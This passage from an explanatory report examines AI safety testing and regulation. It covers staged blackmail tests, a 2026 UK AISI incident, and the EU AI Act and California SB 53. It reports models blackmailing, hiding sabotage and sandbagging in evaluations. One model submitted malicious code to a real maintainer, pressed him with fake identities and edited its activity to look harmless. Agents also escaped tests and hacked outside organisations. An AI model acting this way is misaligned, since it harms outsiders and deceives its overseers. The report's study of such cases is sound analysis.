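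Another objection is that models may recognise a test and play along. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. These figures suggest that suspicion made the model behave better and that the test may therefore have understated the problem, but the researchers did not control what the model concluded, and the runs may have differed in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear pattern. It hid its sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8. UK AISI has tried to keep models from recognising tests by making the scenes more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenes, some with a threat of replacement, that models could not reliably tell from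 ordinary use.

The most fundamental criticism came from inside UK AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming" repeats the mistakes of attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, credited the animals with human traits and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. The human writing used to train models includes many stories about blackmail, and a prompt containing a secret affair and a looming shutdown resembles the start of one, so the model may be continuing the story rather than acting on any desire. A threatening email does the same harm either way, but the cause matters for predicting behaviour, since a desire to survive would affect what the model does in other situations differently from a habit of completing stories.

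METR's 2026 risk report gave demonstrations of this kind little weight. Developers have also become better at getting models to pass them. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Better scores may not show that a model behaves better elsewhere, though. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

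Lynch and colleagues also point to a case outside any test. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is only one case, but as in the staged tests, an AI tried to coerce a person who was blocking its goal.

### A real target in July 2026

UK AISI tests hacking ability by giving AI agents a simulated computer network and asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data. In late July 2026 it ran these tests 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped everything within about an hour.

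UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network by the expected routes, so it targeted a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no harm from any of the actions, though it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

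The test used a real target under artificial conditions. UK AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave people alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to complete it properly. UK AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported.

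Coverage of the incident differed on whom to blame. Liu and Gold (2026), in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, called it the latest example of a model "going rogue". Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. Both descriptions are fair, since the model selected the method itself, using means the institute gave it.

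### What happened when researchers replayed the attack

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. UK AISI's investigation first considered an obvious explanation, that Mythos 5 had attacked because it took the maintainer to be part of the exercise. During the incident, the model had called the people it targeted "personas".

To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks rely on a running summary of their work. The researchers removed misleading words from that summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another AI simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed.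 Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person.

After about four added statements that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 statements, it continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in every one of 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "do not attack", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find those three concerning, but the other 22 suggest that a plain prohibition in July might have prevented much of the trouble.

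Timing also mattered in Anthropic's replays. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), warning the model before the attack began that real people could be harmed cut the 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and clear evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that after several steps the model treats the plan as already approved in its own notes.

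According to Infobae's headline, the model kept attacking a real person although it knew it was causing harm. That describes the replays, in which nobody was attacked. During the real event in July, the model had written that its target was simulated. As in 2025, the article explained the staging but the headline left it out. This time, the headline also merged a staged result with a real event.

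Järviniemi and colleagues argue that the model's belief that it was in a simulation was suspect. They catalogued 15 bad reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was not real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes took dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026. All the bad reasons supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they admit their evidence about training is indirect. Still, their method does much of what *Lessons from a Chimp* called for, since it changes one thing at a time, compares several models and counts results.

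### How well staged results predict conduct

UK AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting after earlier attempts had failed, and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason written for stopping short in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
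| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The model with the worst record in July also did worst here, which is some evidence that staged tests can identify a dangerous tendency. But UK AISI modelled these scenes on the incident, so they are more useful for explaining it than they would have been for predicting it. They are also a poor guide to how often such conduct occurs. In July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and most of the serious conduct came from a single agent. Even a score of zero can be misleading, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into practical obstacles and might have scored differently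 with an easier target.

The blackmail tests came before the incident, so they are the fairer test of prediction. They showed that an agent blocked from its goal might deceive or pressure people, but not what form this would take or what would motivate it. Anthropic called the model's false identities "a severe form of dishonesty" that it had not seen in any internal evaluation. The 2025 headlines were about an AI trying to save itself, but in this case nobody had threatened to replace the model, and Anthropic found that it was pursuing its assigned task throughout, with no aim of its own.

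The blackmail scene also involved a single choice, while the July attack grew over many steps and became harder to interrupt as it went on. A test with one clear dilemma could easily miss this kind of escalation. Asking the model what it would do is even less reliable, because Mythos 5 often condemned the attack and then carried it out.

The July incident weakens one objection to staged tests. Critics had discounted misconduct by models that wrote that their surroundings were fake, but in this incident a model wrote that a real person was fake and attacked him anyway. Anthropic had found something similar when it investigated four earlier incidents, though there an evaluator had mistakenly told Claude that it had no internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. The case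 of GPT-6 Astra remains hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

Good behaviour is now harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. Later Claude models attacked far less but mentioned this possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

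### What changed after the incident

UK AISI itself made the clearest decisions following the incident. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It cites the incident as the reason for these changes, which match the failures it found.

The effect on legislation and government policy is harder to establish. UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the day AI companies met the White House to discuss government review of new models, but that meeting was already arranged, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (Callahan, 2026) reports that sponsors of a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act said the findings added urgency. The byline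 appears to belong to an AI writer, so the report needs confirmation. The sponsors also already had their bill before the findings were disclosed.

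## The European Union's Code of Practice and its test for systemic risk

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, allows regulators to use benchmarks when they decide which models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. It also requires their developers to test those models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to comply.

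### A line drawn in computing power

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Regulators may use benchmarks to judge this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as equivalent to one with such capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

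The Act provides a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, to train it. For a language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With twice as many parameters, it needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ and is over it. A developer can work this out before training starts, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone later prompts the model. A developer over the line must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception.

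The compute figure is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because better training data or algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The EU AI Act therefore states in its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. When the Commission designates a model individually, it must consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data, its performance on benchmarks and how many people and businesses use it. A benchmark result can therefore help justify designating a model below the compute threshold, but the Act does not specify which benchmarks to use or what score is needed.

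### A proposed basket of benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, was partly responsible for filling this gap. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it managed a group of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. The most concrete, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes combining six existing benchmarks and works through an example with four of them.

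| Benchmark | What it tests | Citations by July 2025 | Saturation, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, with ten answer options | 516 | Possibly close |
| GPQA Diamond | Questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 823 | Clearly not, in February 2025 |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 2,411 | Apparently not, in February 2025 |
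| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 5,561 | Plausible by May 2025 |

The other two benchmarks set agents to work on software repairs and machine learning projects.

To combine the scores, Hobbhahn and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which a group of models differs most. With results from more than 30 models, it gave:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

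Each result is expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, and a reference model sets the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, serves as an illustration, but the actual choice of reference model is left to the regulator.

A new model that gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA, 55% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval would have a combined score of 1.25 and count as having high-impact capabilities. If its developer arranged for it to get only 41% on GPQA, the combined score would fall to 0.96 and the model would no longer count. The legal threshold therefore gives some developers a reason to want low scores, though they usually want high ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that not wanting to look incompetent would discourage companies from doing this. They also suggest that if a regulator gets a better result with the same method, the regulator's result should prevail. The second safeguard seems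 stronger, because a company could do badly on the official tests and advertise its results on others.

The example also shows why a benchmark is harder to write into law than a compute figure. The regulator would have to specify how to prompt the model, how much randomness to allow in its answers and how many runs to average. Companies would need to see the questions to check in advance whether the rules apply to them, but published questions may end up in training data.

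A fixed threshold would also go out of date. A model that gets 95% on all four tests scores about 4.4, far above GPT-4o, so the threshold would soon cover models well behind the best. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions every six months. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so raising the threshold could exempt an older model that could still do as much harm as before, just because newer models had overtaken it.

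None of the six benchmarks measures danger directly. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), found that safety benchmarks were still in development and recommended saving the expensive ones for models that pass a capability threshold or will have high-risk uses. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) published the studies with a warning that they do not represent the Commission's position. When the JRC (2025) announced the collection in October, it had candidates for an official test, but the choice of benchmarks and threshold was still open.

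### Nine reasons for caution

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by seven JRC researchers (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the problems with benchmarks in general. It groups the problems under nine headings, including poor documentation, commercial incentives, saturation and risks that nobody has thought to test for.

One medical model seemed to identify collapsed lungs on X-rays very accurately, but it was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that a programming contest site had posted before 5 September 2021 but none that it posted later, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Such mistakes are hard for outsiders to catch. In one study, only four of 24 leading language-model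 benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results. In another, developers reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data for only nine of 30 models.

For regulators, the most worrying problem is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while still scoring well on harmless ones. A company's wish to look competent would not prevent this, since its model would still look competent on other tests. Sandbagging could affect WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge.

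Eriksson and colleagues also warn against trusting a benchmark just because many papers cite it. Hobbhahn and colleagues, writing for the same institution, suggested more than 100 citations as a simple sign of general acceptance, but conceded that such indicators are arbitrary. In their table of candidates, HumanEval was both the most cited benchmark and the most likely to be saturated.

Eriksson and colleagues started their review with well-known critiques, followed the citations, and by default left out papers that propose new benchmarks. The review is therefore a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but a regulator can't learn from it how often these problems occur. Its conclusion is more moderate than its examples. Eriksson and colleagues think benchmarks are currently unfit to be the only or main source of assurance for policymakers, and they want a standard way to judge whether a benchmark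 deserves trust.

These flaws matter less for classification than for proving safety. To classify a model, a regulator only needs to know roughly where it ranks, and Hobbhahn and colleagues cite evidence that rankings tend to carry over from one benchmark to another. A misclassified model gets some unnecessary testing or misses some that it should have had. A company that offers a score as proof that its model can't help build a weapon makes a much stronger claim. The review therefore supports using benchmarks to decide which models need closer examination, but gives little support to a rule that clears a model because its score is low.

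### What the Code asks of developers

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. European standards for doing this may take three years or more, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Until the standards are ready, developers can follow the Code, which is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Two of its chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

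Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework before it releases such a model. The framework sets out which risks it covers, when the company will run evaluations, what safeguards the company will use and who is responsible. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company then identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. It repeats these steps until every risk is acceptable.

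The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes it easier for someone to carry out an attack;
- cyber offence, such as large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

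Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For each one they identify, they must write scenarios of how it could arise, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The Code does not prescribe particular tests. The GPAI Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that signatories will often need to use "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This avoids the problem of a statute naming a benchmark that soon saturates. It also gives evaluators some influence over the law, because a research group that publishes a clearly better test can raise the standard for every signatory without new legislation. But companies and regulators may disagree about what the state of the art is. Paskov and colleagues examined the Act in 2024 and found no standards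 for the quality of the evaluations it required.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company is exempt only if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches early for evaluators and finds nobody suitable.

The second exception could become a loophole, depending on which evaluators count as suitable. On 15 July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says the office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A strict financial test could exclude some of the most experienced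 groups, because several sell tests or services to the companies whose models they examine.

### How close the Code is to the companies' own frameworks

The Code most closely resembles the companies' frameworks in its basic structure. Signatories must define "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do, and say what safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. These tiers are equivalent to the capability thresholds that the companies' frameworks had used since 2023. The match is good evidence that the drafters borrowed from the companies or from METR.

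The Code's rule for going ahead with a model resembles Anthropic's original promise. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards first, and withhold or withdraw the model where necessary. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025 and dropped its own unconditional promise seven months after the Code came out. The two decisions are compatible because each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can now question those criteria.

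Harmful manipulation is different, because here the Code seems to have influenced the companies. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, but the Code's drafters kept manipulation on their list in July. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", the Code's phrase, to its framework. A developer's framework from November 2025, hosted by METR (2025), is organised around the Code's four risks and uses the Act's term "systemic risk" throughout. Both frameworks used this wording after the Code did, which is strong evidence that the Code changed what companies wrote, though it does not establish that they test their models any differently.

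### Who drafted it and who signed

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs of the safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They came from a fairly small field and included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Anka Reuel, who led the study of 24 benchmarks that Eriksson and colleagues cite. Ideas from company frameworks and benchmark research could have reached the text through people like these without any lobbying.

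The Code also attracted a lot of lobbying. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the developers privileged access.

The drafts show some of what each side gained and lost. Early versions listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. In March, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament objected. The final text partly met their demands by requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, but it does not require them to assess discrimination by name. Companies had reason to welcome the reduction in safety commitments from sixteen to ten, which the chairs achieved partly by merging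 them. But the final text kept outside evaluation, which most companies' own frameworks had left to their discretion.

The wording on evaluations also changed. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the first two drafts gave benchmarks as an example of "best-in-class" evaluations. The final text uses the broader idea of the state of the art, which fits the review's advice not to rely on benchmarks alone. The review was public by then, but the timing doesn't show that it influenced the change, since the chairs knew the same literature.

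Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, even though its own framework was among the weaker ones. Its choice suggests that it objected more to the rules on copyright and transparency than to those on testing. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the Act.

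### Enforcement since August 2026

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When enforcement began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists supports them.

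The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

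The safety questions closely follow the Code. Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. This is the clearest sign so far that a regulator now checks a practice that began as voluntary.

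The first real dispute concerns the incidents of that summer. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission was investigating OpenAI in October, whose agent had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026).

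It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the duty to contain a model would begin only after containment had failed. The Commission may have a better argument if a model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, and Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was one of the two models that broke out. The Code offers another argument, since its signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, but it is a voluntary way of complying with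 the Act and can't extend the Act to models it excludes.

The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

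## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

In September 2025, California became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a much stricter bill a year earlier, signed the requirement into law as SB 53. Much of the law's content comes from documents that companies were already writing voluntarily. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

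### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10²⁶ operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes what SB 1047 would have required of developers. Before training a model, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent "critical harm". Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

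This sequence of testing, safeguards and a decision on release resembles Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But under SB 1047 the developer would not have made the final decision on what counted as an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance, and a new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence, and 30% for later ones.

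Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but would not accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

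Governor Newsom's objection to the threshold cannot fully explain his veto of SB 1047, because he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differ much more in what they demand of a covered company. SB 53 leaves out three parts of SB 1047 that, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), critics had attacked: new liability for harm, a shutdown requirement, and a rule that cloud computing companies must check on their customers.

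Wiener replied in a press release that the companies had made admirable commitments, but that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". His second bill made such commitments enforceable without specifying what they should be.

### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how the state should regulate frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

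The reason for trusting developers is that they know more about their own models than anyone else does. A government can use that expertise if it requires them to disclose what they find and how they manage the risks. Verification comes from outside evaluators, employees who can report problems safely, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

Much of the recent evidence in the report comes from the companies' own tests. OpenAI rated its risk as Medium for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic warned in February 2025 of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and added them in May. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues considered the biology results especially striking and cited o3's performance against expert virologists on SecureBio's test. Their citation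 is a documented link between that test and the California legislature.

The frameworks also shaped this evidence. The companies defined the levels "Medium" and "ASL-3" themselves, so a state official who read that a model was approaching one was relying on the company's judgement of what mattered as well as its measurements. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that evaluation techniques were "nascent and ad hoc". They also drew on the International AI Safety Report and the history of other industries.

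Tobacco companies publicly promoted doubt about the harm from smoking even though their own research had confirmed it. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, yet the company described such forecasts as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco case to argue for disclosure, and the oil case to argue that outsiders should check what companies disclose. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They chose both cases knowing how badly they had ended, so the cases are better illustrations of the argument than tests of it.

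The report also drew on the same small field of experts as the European Code of Practice. Anka Reuel, one of the Code's chairs, was in the writing group, and two other chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, reviewed a draft.

### Whether rules should wait for better tests

Newsom's demand for a law based on "empirical evidence and science" was part of a wider dispute about "evidence-based policy", or how much officials should know before they regulate AI. The case for waiting is that the tests are poor. Models that beat virologists on a written test later gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory, so a state that had banned every model above a certain score on that test would have relied on an unvalidated measure. A company might also spend years meeting a requirement that had little to do with the real danger, and legislatures are slow to repeal rules that turn out to be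 useless.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof delays action and leads governments to neglect some risks entirely. Familiar, measurable harms are easier to document than new ones. Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessment.

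The two sides disagree most about where the missing evidence will come from. Developers hold much of it, including the results of tests on unreleased models, and they have no duty to publish it unless a law creates one. Waiting a few years might do little harm if university scientists could produce the evidence unaided, but a government that waits for proof without requiring disclosure may wait a long time.

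Bommasani and colleagues took a position close to Casper's. They accepted that early rules might be ineffective, but argued that evidence should include forecasts, simulations and history as well as harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage.

Casper and colleagues' argument works better for disclosure than for a ban like the one in SB 1047, because an unnecessary report wastes only some staff time, whereas a ban could needlessly keep a useful model from everyone. Disclosure does not settle how much evidence would justify a stricter rule, and SB 53 leaves that decision to future legislatures.

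### Who SB 53 covers and what they must do

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later training as well as the original run, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). If a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

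Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not qualify. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework.

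In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 could miss smaller but dangerous models therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed.

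The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
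- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count. This exclusion follows the same reasoning as an uplift study.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also cover the company's use of recognised standards and outside evaluators, its protection of model weights, its response to incidents, its internal governance and its procedure for updates. Finally, it must address risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it.

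With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a company's best model without triggering a report under SB 53. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly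 raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met any of these conditions unless the model had also deceived OpenAI.

SB 53 also protects "covered employees", who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and tell them every month what the company has done about the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

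### How company practice entered the statute

In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the idea came from the major developers, which it said had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as a best practice. It said a law was needed because not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough.

The binding text also uses the companies' vocabulary. Frameworks may use "multiple-tiered thresholds", as Anthropic's safety levels did, and developers may meet their reporting duties through "a system card or model card". A company that already published thorough system cards could therefore meet those duties with little extra writing.

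SB 53 closely follows what was already common in company policies. Of the nine elements METR looked for in twelve companies' policies, the law requires a framework to address five: safeguards, accountability, updates, security for model weights, and capability thresholds. Each of these already appeared in at least nine of the twelve policies. The law does not require a company to state when it would halt development or to test its models at full strength, which were the two least common elements.

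The drafters brought the bill closer to company practice as it advanced. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions, an earlier text required a "safety and security protocol" that described a company's testing procedures "in specific detail". The final text replaced this with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company "approaches" each subject.

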